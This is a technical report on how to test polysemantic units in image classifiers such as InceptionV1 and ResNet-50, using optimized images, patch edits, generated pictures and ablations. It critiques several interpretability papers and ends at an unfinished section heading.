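# Testing polysemantic convolutional units by ablation and activation

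## What is a polysemantic unit, and what do its strongest images show?

A polysemantic unit is a component of an artificial neural network that responds to two or more unrelated features of its input. The standard example is a unit in an image classifier that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually identify such units by looking at the images that activate them most. These images show what accompanies the unit's firing, but not what in the image causes it or what the rest of the network does with the signal. To answer either question, researchers must intervene by editing the image, removing the unit (an "ablation"), cutting some of its inputs, or activating it more strongly than the image would.

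### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many units, often hundreds. Each unit is a learned filter, a small window of weights, perhaps 3-by-3, that the network slides across the grid. At every position, the network multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The result is the unit's activation at that position. Together, the activations form the unit's activation map, which shows roughly where the image matches the filter. A 14-by-14 map holds 196 activations, and the unit "fires" where they are well above zero.

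Much of the literature uses "neuron" for a filter, its activation map, or a single position in that map. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses "neuron" only for a single position and "channel" for the whole map. In this report, a unit is a channel, meaning the filter together with its entire map.

Filters in the first layer take pixels as input, while filters in later layers take the previous layer's maps, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing the article, describes a build-up from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

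The last step turns maps into a verdict. A classifier of this kind typically averages each map in its last convolutional layer down to one number and then scores every class with a weighted sum:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k W_{ck}\,\bar{a}_k$$

Here $\bar{a}_k$ is the average activation of unit $k$, $W_{ck}$ is the weight that connects unit $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant for the class. The score $z_c$ is the class's logit. Suppose a unit averages 2.0 on an image and has a weight of 0.5 for "tabby cat" and −0.3 for "sports car". It adds 1.0 to the tabby logit and subtracts 0.6 from the sports car logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Units in earlier layers have no weights that connect them directly to classes. They affect the logits only through the layers in between, which can amplify a signal, cancel it or leave it without effect.

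### Unit 4e:55

The cat-and-car unit is in InceptionV1, a classifier also called GoogLeNet. According to *Summit* (2019), a paper on visualising such networks, the correct class is among InceptionV1's five highest-scoring classes 89.5% of the time on ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The network's main layers are nine modules, named mixed3a to mixed5b. The cat-and-car unit is unit 55 of mixed4e, or 4e:55, so two more modules come between it and the final scoring.

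*Feature Visualization* contains the first account of unit 4e:55. The article makes images by optimisation, starting from random noise and repeatedly changing each pixel slightly in the direction that raises a unit's activation. The basic procedure yields one image per unit, which may show only one of several things that excite the unit. The article therefore also optimises several images at once and rewards them for differing from each other. For 4e:55, this produced images of cats, foxes and cars. The article prints them beside the unit's dataset examples, the images from a real collection that activate the unit most strongly, and describes a unit that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. It does not explain how 4e:55 was picked, but every channel in the network had been visualised, so the unit was presumably chosen as a striking example and not at random.

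*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made the unit famous a little over two years later. It describes the unit as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs. The earlier description included foxes but not legs, which suggests that such descriptions depend partly on the describer. Olah and colleagues also flatly deny that the unit responds to "some commonality of cars and cat faces". They base this on the optimised images, in which they see the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no subtle common element.

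That is weak support by the essay's own standard. For units that detect curves, Olah and colleagues list seven lines of evidence, including synthetic curves drawn at chosen angles, photographs rotated step by step, the weights leading into and out of the unit, and a hand-built replacement. For 4e:55 they offer only the optimised images and the dataset examples, which might conceal a common element. For example, two round, bright spots on either side of a central shape would fit both a cat's face and a car's headlights, although they would not explain the response to legs.

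AISafety.info's popular explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* offers a better argument against a common element. If the unit detected sleekness, other sleek things, such as a snake or a ferret, should also appear among the images that activate it strongly. The explainer adds that researchers have run experiments like this on units like this one and found only cats and cars. However, neither of the two articles on 4e:55 reports a test with snakes or ferrets. The argument also rules out only one candidate at a time, so ruling out sleekness does not rule out the headlights.

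Neither article reports an ablation of 4e:55 or measures how its firing affects the score of any cat or car class, and no later ablation appears to have been published. Anyone running one would need to check which copy of the network they have. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) warns that the version distributed with PyTorch, a common programming library, differs from the original InceptionV1, so unit 55 may not be the same unit in both.

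Other units besides 4e:55 are polysemantic. The same paper shows a unit in a later InceptionV1 layer that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, "and maybe boats". *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) reports that 31% of 128 randomly sampled units in an image classifier were judged polysemantic on manual inspection, meaning that they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Some evidence suggests that polysemanticity increases towards the output. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scored units in two stages of ResNet-50, another widely studied classifier, for polysemanticity. The median unit in the later stage scored higher than three quarters of the units in the earlier stage.

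### One thing from several sides, or several things

A unit can have very mixed images without being polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 unit that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Left and right profiles have little in common pixel by pixel, and the network processes them over three layers in separate, mirrored pathways that inhibit each other. It then joins the pathways in a unit that either one can excite. That unit still responds to only one thing, a dog's head. Their essay's glossary calls any unit that responds to several different cases "multifaceted" and counts polysemantic units as the special kind whose cases are unrelated. A "pure" unit responds to a single underlying variable.

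Whether a unit counts as polysemantic then depends on what "unrelated" means, and so far a person looking at pictures has decided that. Classes that look unrelated may still share a visual feature that helps the network recognise them, and this possibility has to be ruled out. People easily miss such features. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) explains one ResNet-50 unit as "birdhouse, slot machine, wind instrument, rodent", with a numerical weight for each. A rival automatic method labelled the same unit "animals and things with black dots", which suggests a feature they may share. The entrance of a birdhouse and the finger holes of an ocarina are dark round spots, and so perhaps are a rodent's eyes.

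A feature shared by a unit's strongest images may explain only part of its activation. *TinyEmo* (2024), a paper on a small model that reasons about emotions in pictures rather than a convolutional classifier, describes a unit whose ten strongest images showed mostly babies and cats with open mouths. Editing one photograph to close the cat's mouth lowered the activation from 3.29 to 1.84. So the open mouth accounts for 44% of the activation on that image, and the paper acknowledges that the rest has some other source. One edited image isn't enough to show whether the babies and cats share that source too.

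Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, describe a unit in a late layer that fires for turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. They could not tell whether it responds to each of these separately or to something they all share, perhaps a kind of outline.

### Superposition

Polysemantic units are usually explained by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading features over shared units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* gives a small example. Unit A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and unit B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A car unit in the next layer takes input from both. Suppose each contributes 1 when it fires and the car unit's constant is −1.5. A clock face excites only A, so the total is −0.5 and the car unit stays at zero. A wheel excites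 both, so the total is 0.5 and the car unit fires. A clock face and a dumbbell in the same place would also excite both and make the car unit fire by mistake, so superposition is useful only when the features that share units seldom occur together. It can greatly increase the number of features a layer stores, because a layer of *n* units has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Olah and colleagues report something similar in InceptionV1, where a car feature spreads over units that mainly detect dogs. Polysemantic units are not proof of superposition, though, since a layer with fewer features than units could still have them if its features lay across several units instead of along single ones.

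### The response claim and the use claim

Calling unit 4e:55 polysemantic involves two claims. The response claim is that certain features in the image each cause the unit to fire on their own, in this case eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and car fronts. The use claim is that the unit's firing changes the network's output for certain classes, in this case the logits for cats and cars. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction. They write that a description of a component can give the cause of its activation or what happens after it activates, and preferably gives both.

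Either claim can be true without the other. Cars might excite 4e:55 strongly while other car-responsive units cancel its signal in mixed5a, so that the unit doesn't change any car logit. The response claim would then be true for cars, but the use claim would be false. Conversely, a pure unit that responds only to fur could affect many classes if the network used it for dogs, cats and bears.

Sharkey and colleagues object that dataset examples give only correlational explanations of a component's activation, and that researchers in the field have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. When the examples show cats and cars, they seem to support the claim that the unit detects both, and it is easy to infer from this that the network uses the unit to recognise them. The objection about correlation applies to these two claims in different ways.

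The response claim is hard to establish from top images, partly because objects in photographs appear with other features, such as the sky behind a building or the stitching on a baseball. *Feature Visualization* shows units in mixed4a whose dataset examples and optimised images suggest different things, under captions such as "Baseball—or stripes?" and "Buildings—or sky?". A set of top images full of cars is also full of headlights, number plates, asphalt and horizontal reflections, and nothing in the set favours one over another. People then tend to choose the feature they have a noun for. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, a unit that looked like a bullring detector turned out to respond to fields in general.

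Even sensible names fit loosely. That paper measured how well a description matches a unit by comparing the image regions the description applies to with the regions where the unit fires. The score is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match would score 1. The best single concept for each unit scored 0.059 on average, and the best logical formula of up to ten concepts scored 0.099.

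Researchers also tend to look only at the very top of the range. Nine images out of 1.2 million are less than 0.001%. For one of the ResNet-50 units in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, the top 0.01% of images give activations between 7.05 and 8.46, while images ranked between the top 1% and the top 10% still give more than 1.2. That lower band would hold over 100,000 images in a collection the size of ImageNet, and they may show neither cats nor cars. A unit may look pure at the top and mixed below, or have two clear subjects at the top and a dozen faint ones below. Sampling images from the whole range, as *Feature Visualization* recommends, is an easy remedy for this weakness, but the sample will still show only correlations.

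A unit's apparent meaning also depends on which collection of images is searched. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, a language model, in which people gave the same internal direction very different meanings depending on the dataset that supplied the examples. Likewise, someone who searched a collection without vehicles for the top images of 4e:55 would report a cat unit. The review also notes that the top images for arbitrarily chosen directions, which mix many units, often share a plausible theme. *Feature Visualization* reports the same of random directions, though at a lower rate than for single units. A theme in the top images is therefore weak evidence that the unit is a meaningful part of the network.

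Dataset examples are even weaker evidence for the use claim, because a unit's activation depends only on the image and on the layers before it. If someone set every weight leading out of 4e:55 to zero, the unit would no longer affect the classifier's output, but its dataset examples would be the same images in the same order.

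## Do the unrelated things in those images make the unit fire?

The response claim is causal, so we test it by changing the image and measuring the unit's activation while keeping the network fixed. If car fronts make 4e:55 fire, adding one to an image should raise the unit's activation, and removing one should lower it.

### Images optimised from noise

Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualization already provides such a test. They write that it "establishes a causal link", because "everything in the resulting image was added to cause the neuron to fire more". If the image shows a car without the road that accompanies it in photographs, the unit doesn't need the road to fire.

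For optimised images, the answer is close to yes. The image does make the unit fire, and *Feature Visualization* obtained separate images of cats and cars for 4e:55, so each seems to excite the unit without the other. But researchers usually add constraints to the optimisation, and Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, point out that these may affect how faithfully the image shows what excites the unit. Some of what appears may be there to satisfy the constraints.

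A larger gap lies between optimised images and photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the two have nothing to do with each other. They took the unit in InceptionV1's last layer that scores one class, say feathers (F), and another that scores donuts (D). They then trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image or the noise it starts from. A new unit, A, combines the three:

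$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F - k(1-E))$$

Here $k$ is a number larger than any activation. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals the feather score. During optimization, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals the donut score. Visualizing A therefore produces a donut, although A responds to feathers in every photograph that E classifies correctly. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualization, with no change in accuracy.

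Nobody tampered with InceptionV1 in this way, so it matters more whether an ordinary network also processes the two sorts of image differently. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues fed it photographs of each class along with the visualization of that class's unit, and compared the activations layer by layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. A visualization and a photograph of the same class scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

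This comparison means we can't assume that what excites 4e:55 in the optimised image also excites it in photographs. It doesn't refute the unit's visualizations, though, because it used class units in the last layer, and an optimised cat with strange colours could differ from a real one in hundreds of units while still having the whiskers that matter.

Even a perfectly faithful visualization would show only the peak of the unit's response. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing the images with the highest and lowest activations barely helps predict the activation on any other image. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint between the two extreme activations, which can still be wrong by half the range. Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't reduce that error. Optimised images therefore can't reveal the weaker responses that top dataset examples also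 miss. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

### Covering part of a photograph

People who know what excites a unit should be able to predict how hiding part of an image affects its activation. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on units sampled from nine layers of InceptionV1. They showed each participant nine images that strongly excite a unit, then two copies of another photograph that also strongly excites it. Each copy had a different part hidden by a 90-by-90-pixel square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. The participant had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

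Random guessing would score 50%. Participants who saw no reference images scored 60%, presumably because the more important part of a picture is often obvious. Those who saw optimised images scored 67%, and those who saw other kinds of reference, including ordinary photographs, scored 66% to 67%. So optimised images helped a little, but there is no sign that they showed what makes a unit fire better than ordinary photographs did.

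Covering the car with a square in each of a unit's top car photographs, and the cat in each of its top cat photographs, is also a useful test on its own. If covering the car hardly changes the unit's activation, the unit was responding to something else in the scene. But covering an object can show only that the activation depends on it in that photograph. To show that the object is enough to activate the unit, one has to add it to a picture that lacked it.

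### Swapping patches between photographs

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Manan Gupta and Dhruv Kumar tried this on units they had identified as polysemantic. They used ResNet-50 and small images from Tiny-ImageNet, which they enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels.

For each unit, the researchers found the 50 places in the image collection where it activated most strongly and cut out a patch around each. They passed the patches through CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which turned each patch into a list of 512 numbers. Patches with similar content get similar lists. They then used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the patches into two to five clusters.

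To choose the number of clusters, they used the silhouette score. For one patch, let $a$ be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. The patch's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A patch with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$ scores 0.6. Scores near 1 mean the clusters are tight and far apart, while scores near 0 mean the division is arbitrary.

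Their Polysemanticity Index combines three measurements:

- S is the average silhouette of the 50 patches.
- Q measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images that the patches came from.
- D measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster, as the gap between the best-matching phrase and the runner-up from a list of 1,602.

Each measurement could be above zero by luck, so they compared it with a "null", a set of 20 scores computed on randomised data. They converted the difference into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a result no better than the null, and multiplied the numbers for the three measurements. A unit that does no better than the null on all three measurements gets 0.125. One high scorer was unit 1680 in layer4, the network's last stage. The unit's patches were split between upright, column-like structures (54%) and foliage (46%).

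A high index doesn't show that a unit is polysemantic, however. A unit that responds to dark round holes, for example, would fire for both birdhouses and ocarinas. CLIP would put the birdhouses in one cluster and the ocarinas in another, the clusters would match the class labels, and each would have an obvious name. The unit would therefore get a high index even though it responds to a single feature.

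The swaps were supposed to test whether the clusters matter to the unit. Gupta and Kumar took ten high-scoring units in layer4, out of 2,048. For each, they replaced the patch that excited the unit most in an image and measured the change in activation. They compared a patch from the same cluster with four controls:

| Change to the image | Effect on the activation at the original peak |
|---|---|
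| Aligned: a patch from the same cluster replaces the peak patch | Rose by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's typical range |
| Non-aligned: a patch from the unit's other cluster replaces it | Fell |
| Random: a patch from an unrelated unit replaces it | Fell |
| Shuffled position: the aligned patch goes somewhere else | About zero |
| Ablate elsewhere: a different region of the image changes | No comparable rise |

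The differences between the aligned patch and the controls were statistically significant. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the clusters are features that cause the unit to fire.

The shuffled-position result adds little. Gupta and Kumar take it to show that the unit is sensitive to where the feature appears, but they measured the unit at the old position, where the original patch was still in place. A convolutional unit applies the same filter at every position, so the moved patch may well have excited it at the new one.

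### The patch from the other cluster

The fall after a non-aligned swap is a bigger problem. If unit 1680 responds to both columns and foliage, replacing a column with a foliage patch should keep the activation high. The patch was one of the 50 strongest in the collection, so the unit responded strongly to it in its original photograph. Gupta and Kumar attribute the fall to the unit's specific sensitivity to features of one prototype, their word for a cluster's typical patch. But that describes a unit with one preferred feature, which is the opposite of what the index was meant to detect.

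The idea of a shared feature doesn't explain the fall either. If columns and foliage both excited the unit through, say, their vertical lines, either patch would supply them. At least three explanations remain:

- **The cause stayed behind.** Something around the foliage, outside the patch, excited the unit in the original photograph. In that case the response claim is false for foliage.
- **The new surroundings interfered.** Counting back through the convolutions, a unit at the end of layer4 takes input from an area over 400 pixels wide, more than the whole 224-pixel image. A foliage patch in a street scene is still surrounded by street, while a column patch fits in.
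- **The activation fell only part of the way.** Suppose the original image gives 10, the foliage patch 7 and a patch of no interest 1. Both swaps lower the activation, but foliage clearly excites the unit.

The third explanation would be easy to check by comparing the non-aligned patches with the random ones, but Gupta and Kumar's significance tests compare only the aligned patch with each control. Until someone compares the non-aligned and random patches, the experiment supports only the conclusion that, within a given scene, these ten units respond more to a patch that resembles the one it replaces. It doesn't establish that any of them responds to two things.

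### What the random rotations can show

The index has a separate problem in its null for S, the cluster score. Gupta and Kumar say they made each randomised data set by applying a random rotation to all 50 of a unit's patches, treating each patch's 512 numbers as a point in space. As they note, rotation preserves distances. But the silhouette depends only on distances, so the rotated patches form the same clusters with the same score, and the comparison can't show whether the original patches are more clustered than chance.

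If the null scores equal the real score, their difference is zero and every unit gets an S of 0.5, apart from small variations caused by K-means's random starting points. S then can't distinguish a unit with two sharp clusters from one with none. But Gupta and Kumar report that S alone perfectly separated real layer4 units from the null, and say that the rotations destroy the geometric structure. Neither statement is consistent with equal scores, so their code probably did something else.

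It may have rotated each patch by a different random amount. That would destroy the clusters, but it would also scatter the patches in random directions, unlike any set of real photographs. Even fifty photographs of dogs would probably look more clustered than such a null. A more useful comparison would be with 50 patches chosen at random from the collection, or with the top patches of a unit known to respond to a single feature, to see whether the unit's patches cluster any better than those.

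The earlier depth comparison, in which ResNet-50's later units looked more polysemantic, depends on this index. The ranking of units is also unstable. Cutting the number of patches from 50 to 40 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.42. Replacing CLIP's text encoder with another version gave D scores that correlated with the originals at about 0.21.

### Pictures made to order

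In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) generate new pictures of whatever a unit supposedly responds to, instead of moving patches around. They take the unit's 20 strongest images, crop each to the region that excites it, and cluster the crops. They then use CLIP to pick descriptions for each cluster and an image generator such as Stable Diffusion to draw pictures from each description. The activation rate is the share of these pictures on which the unit fires strongly relative to its usual activations.

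The top images for unit 162 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, suggested two features, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Pictures of curly coats had an activation rate of 0.98, compared with only 0.26 for pictures of small round beards. Someone who looked only at the top images would have listed both features, even though the beards probably weren't what made the unit fire.

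This may be common. On ResNet-50, descriptions from CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods by this measure, had an average activation rate of 58%, so about four in ten pictures made to match a unit's label failed to activate it. Ji and colleagues reached 86%, but their method discards descriptions that fail the test, which accounts for some of the improvement.

A high activation rate doesn't show how broad the feature is. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires for pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Inspecting only the top images favours labels that are too broad, such as "animal", which looks perfect because every image that excites the unit shows an animal. Generating pictures from a label favours labels that are too narrow, such as "dog", which looks perfect because every dog excites the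 unit.

Narrow labels are the main danger when testing a supposedly polysemantic unit. "Birdhouse" and "ocarina" would both pass the test for a unit that detects dark round holes, so the unit would seem to have two unrelated features. Generated pictures also include things that usually appear with the requested object. A picture of the front of a car, for example, will probably include a road.

Editing an existing picture avoids some of this, because most of the picture stays the same. Closing the cat's mouth in the photograph described earlier was one such edit. Researchers have begun to automate these tests with agents, programs that choose their own next experiment. Ji and colleagues describe one, MAIA, that combines tools to run repeated experiments on units in vision models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lists tools that retrieve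 the highest-scoring images, generate new ones from prompts, and edit images according to instructions. Another tool describes the pictures without access to the agent's current hypotheses, which makes those hypotheses less likely to bias the descriptions. The tools measure a classifier's confidence in its answer, but they could measure a unit's activation instead.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* goes further and measures the classifier's prediction. It starts from the weight between a unit in the last hidden layer and a class, then edits an image by pasting in something that should excite or inhibit that unit. The paper reports that these "copy-paste" images can change the prediction in predictable ways. This is a useful check on an explanation but weak evidence about any single unit, because a pasted object excites many units at once, and any of them may have changed the prediction.

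### Features that excite a unit by being absent

All these tests look for something in the image that makes the unit fire. A unit can also fire partly because something is missing from the image, and the images that activate it most strongly will never show what is missing.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a feature if adding the feature to an image lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit needs a negative weight from whatever detects the feature, and a source of positive input to keep it active when the feature is absent. The researchers trained a tiny network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel among its red and blue ones. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from the red-and-blue detector and a negative weight from the green detector. The patches that activate this output most show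 red and blue pixels, but they don't show that green affects it.

To look for the same thing in full-sized classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most excited each unit in the last convolutional layer and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner. The patch was either random, one of those that excited the unit most, or one of those that excited it least. These are the average activations over all units:

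| Patch in the corner | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

A random patch makes little difference, so the large drops aren't just a reaction to a strange-looking corner. Hesse and colleagues compared the least activating patches with random ones for each unit and found a significant effect in all 512 units of VGG19 and in 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. In ResNet-50's two middle stages, the average drop was proportionally much smaller, from 0.24 to 0.18 and from 0.45 to 0.38.

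These figures may overstate how much the patches suppress the response to the rest of the image. The activations are averages over the whole map, taken before the network replaces negative values with zero. A corner with a large negative value pulls down the average even if the response to the dog in the middle hasn't changed. Measuring the activation on the dog would show whether that response changed.

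In the cases Hesse and colleagues examined, a unit that helped to recognise one class was often suppressed by patches showing parts of similar classes. One unit responds to border collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Some units were suppressed by several different things, just as a unit can be activated by several.

Their table also gives the broadest support here for the ordinary response claim. Pasting in a unit's most activating patches raised its average activation by about 30% in VGG19 and 39% in ResNet-50, even though the patches sat in the corner of an unrelated spot in the scene. Strange surroundings therefore don't generally stop a patch from activating a unit, so the falls in Gupta and Kumar's experiment are harder to attribute to surroundings alone. But Hesse and colleagues didn't sort the patches by subject, so for a unit with two apparent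 features, the rise might come entirely from one of them.

The same experiment exposes a weakness in labels based on overlap. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* describes some units with formulas that contain a NOT, such as "water or river, and not blue". The NOT describes where the unit didn't fire, and the concept that follows it doesn't necessarily inhibit the unit. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of that concept, the average activation was almost the same as with a random patch (2.51 against 2.53 in VGG19, and 0.15 for both in ResNet-50).

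Pasting patches into an image can also give a misleading picture of what a unit does for the classifier. Hesse and colleagues took images that ResNet-50 classified correctly and pasted in eight patches that suppress the most important unit for each image. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, against 8% for random patches. But the patches also excited other units, which added evidence for other classes. When they capped every unit's activation at its original value, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, against 3.5% for random patches. Most of the original effect had therefore come from exciting other units rather than from suppression.

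### Testing two features separately

A unit that supposedly responds to two features needs a test of each one on its own, against the same background. For 4e:55 and a given background, the basic set is four pictures: the background alone, the background with a cat's face, with a car's front, and with both. Let $a_0$, $a_{cat}$, $a_{car}$ and $a_{both}$ be the unit's activations. The effect of the cat is $a_{cat} - a_0$, and the effect of the car is $a_{car} - a_0$. If both are clearly positive, each object excites the unit without the other. The fourth picture shows whether they interfere:

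$$I = a_{both} - a_{cat} - a_{car} + a_0$$

If $I$ is negative, the unit responds less to the pair than the sum of the separate effects. This could be the kind of suppression that Hesse and colleagues describe, but it could also come from the measurement. If the cat and the car are far apart and the measure is the highest value in the activation map, $I$ will be negative even if neither object changes the response to the other, because the maximum counts only the stronger response. Comparing the activation at the cat's position with and without the car avoids this problem. It also helps to record activations before negative values are set to zero, since a unit far below zero may rise considerably without firing.

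The four pictures don't rule out a shared feature. That takes edits to parts of the objects, chosen to suit the rival explanation. Suppose the rival is that 4e:55 detects two bright spots on either side of a central shape. Then the predictions would be:

| What excites the unit | Whole cat face | Whole car front | Car front, headlights removed | Two bright spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat faces and car fronts, separately | High | High | Reduced or high | Low |
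| Paired bright spots | High | High | Low | High |
| Cat faces, plus roads that accompany cars | High | Low | Low | Low |

The car front in this table is on a plain background. If the unit doesn't fire for it there but does fire for it on a road, a picture of the empty road would show whether the road alone makes the unit fire or whether it fires only when both are present. Cat legs, the third thing in the usual description of 4e:55, need separate pictures.

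Removing a feature is harder than adding one because, as Hesse and colleagues point out, whatever fills the gap is also part of the image and may excite or suppress the unit. For example, covering a car's headlights with grey discs might create two new spots that the unit responds to. One remedy is to fill the gap in several ways and see whether the result holds. Another is to make an equally large edit to a part that shouldn't matter, such as the car's roof, and compare the results. Pasted objects should likewise be compared with a patch that has the same size and equally sharp edges but unrelated content.

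Simple features are easier to test. When Olah and colleagues showed InceptionV1's curve detectors synthetic curves, the units fired only near the expected orientation, and they did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. For dog heads, they suggest using a 3D model to render the same head from different angles. 3D models of a cat and a car would allow a similar test of unit 4e:55, because one object could replace the other while the lighting and background stayed fixed.

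The test should also use cats and cars that weren't used to form the hypothesis. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend keeping the images that suggest an explanation separate from those that test it. Patches from a unit's top 50 were selected because they excite it, so they will probably excite it again, but the cause may be an odd reflection or an unusual texture that other cars lack. A few dozen ordinary car fronts on a few dozen backgrounds would show whether 4e:55 responds to car fronts in general or only to those in its top images.

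## How is a unit ablated, and how is the effect on each class measured?

We test whether a classifier uses a unit by ablating it while keeping the images fixed. An ablation overwrites the unit's activation, and the later layers then compute the class scores as usual. If the classifier uses one unit to recognise both clocks and cauliflowers, ablating that unit should lower its scores for both.

### The procedure

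1. Run the classifier on labelled images that it wasn't trained on, and record the logits and the prediction for each.
2. Choose a unit and a replacement for its activation map.
3. Run the same images again, writing the replacement into the map before the next layer reads it.
4. Compare the two runs, one class at a time.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ablate a unit by forcing its output to zero, and they leave the rest of the network unchanged, with no retraining. Retraining would instead test whether the network can learn to do without the unit. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) ablated groups of neurons in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and then trained the networks further on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Accuracy recovered unless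 the group was the 10% of neurons with the largest weights, in which case it stayed near the chance level of 10%. Even where accuracy recovered, the network may have used the ablated neurons before.

The test images should be new to the network because a classifier may have memorised some of its training images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. Those networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the correct labels as the researchers removed units.

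### What to put in the unit's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a unit's activation can do damage. The replacement can delete information, so that later layers no longer receive this unit's signal that the picture contains a clock. It can also "spoof" later layers by inserting false information, such as a strong clock signal in a picture of a dog. Only the damage from deletion shows what the network used the unit for.

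The three common replacements carry different risks of spoofing:

| Replacement | What it asks | Risk for a clock-and-cauliflower unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What does the classifier do if the unit never fires? | Later layers may never have seen an empty map from this unit |
| Mean over many images | What does it do if the unit's signal is the same for every image? | Every picture gets a faint trace of clock or cauliflower |
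| Value on another image | What does it do if the signal belongs to the wrong picture? | The other picture may also contain a clock |

Zero is an ordinary value for most units in a convolutional classifier, because the network replaces negative totals with zero. A unit that fires only for clocks and cauliflowers is at zero across most of the area of most photographs. But a unit that responds to a common texture may fire somewhere in every photograph, so its activation map is never entirely zero. Other kinds of component have no natural resting value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a paper on language models, calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason.

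Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing maps with their means did significantly more damage than replacing them with zeros, so using the mean isn't always safer. A likely reason is that a usually inactive unit has a mean slightly above zero, a value it seldom takes on real images. The experiment also replaced many maps at once, so these small false activations could add up.

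Li and Janson found the opposite order in GPT-2-small, a language model. They searched for the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x;a),\,M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x;a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. Any constant removes all of the component's information about the input, so any damage beyond what the best constant does must be spoofing. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as a value from another input. Most of the damage from those three replacements was therefore spoofing. These components were attention heads and larger blocks, which don't rest at zero as convolutional units do, so the percentages probably don't apply to convolutional units.

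The choice of replacement value seems to matter more when an experiment replaces many components. When *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) replaced only the parts of a transformer that a prediction depended on, the results with zeros, means and values from other inputs were within seven percentage points of each other. When it kept only those parts and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with values from other inputs.

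When we ablate a polysemantic unit by replacing its activation with a mean, we should compute that mean over images of all classes. If we averaged over clock pictures only, the replacement would be the unit's typical activation on clocks, and the classifier would recognise clocks nearly as well as before, even if it relied heavily on the unit.

Another option is to take the replacement value from an edited copy of the same picture, with the clock painted out. This removes the unit's response to the clock and keeps its response to everything else in the scene. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation, since the replacement still depends on the picture and may contain some information about the answer. However, if a unit is thought to respond to two features, this method can test them one at a time.

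### Making sure that the unit is gone

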